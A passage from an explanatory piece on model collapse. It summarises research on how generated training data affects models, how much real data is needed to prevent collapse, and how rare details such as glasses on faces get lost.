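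Generated data can do harm even when error is bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave a worse final model than training on real data alone. Kazdan and colleagues found that a little generated data helped when real data were scarce, but any amount hurt when real data were plentiful. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the bound, because error can stop falling without growing.

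How much real data is needed is still an open question. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the maximum amount of generated data a loop can use and still avoid collapse. Keeping 10% of the original data limited the damage over nine generations in the *Nature* experiment, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to stop collapse.

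Accumulation may also protect common content better than rare content. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, keeping all the data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.
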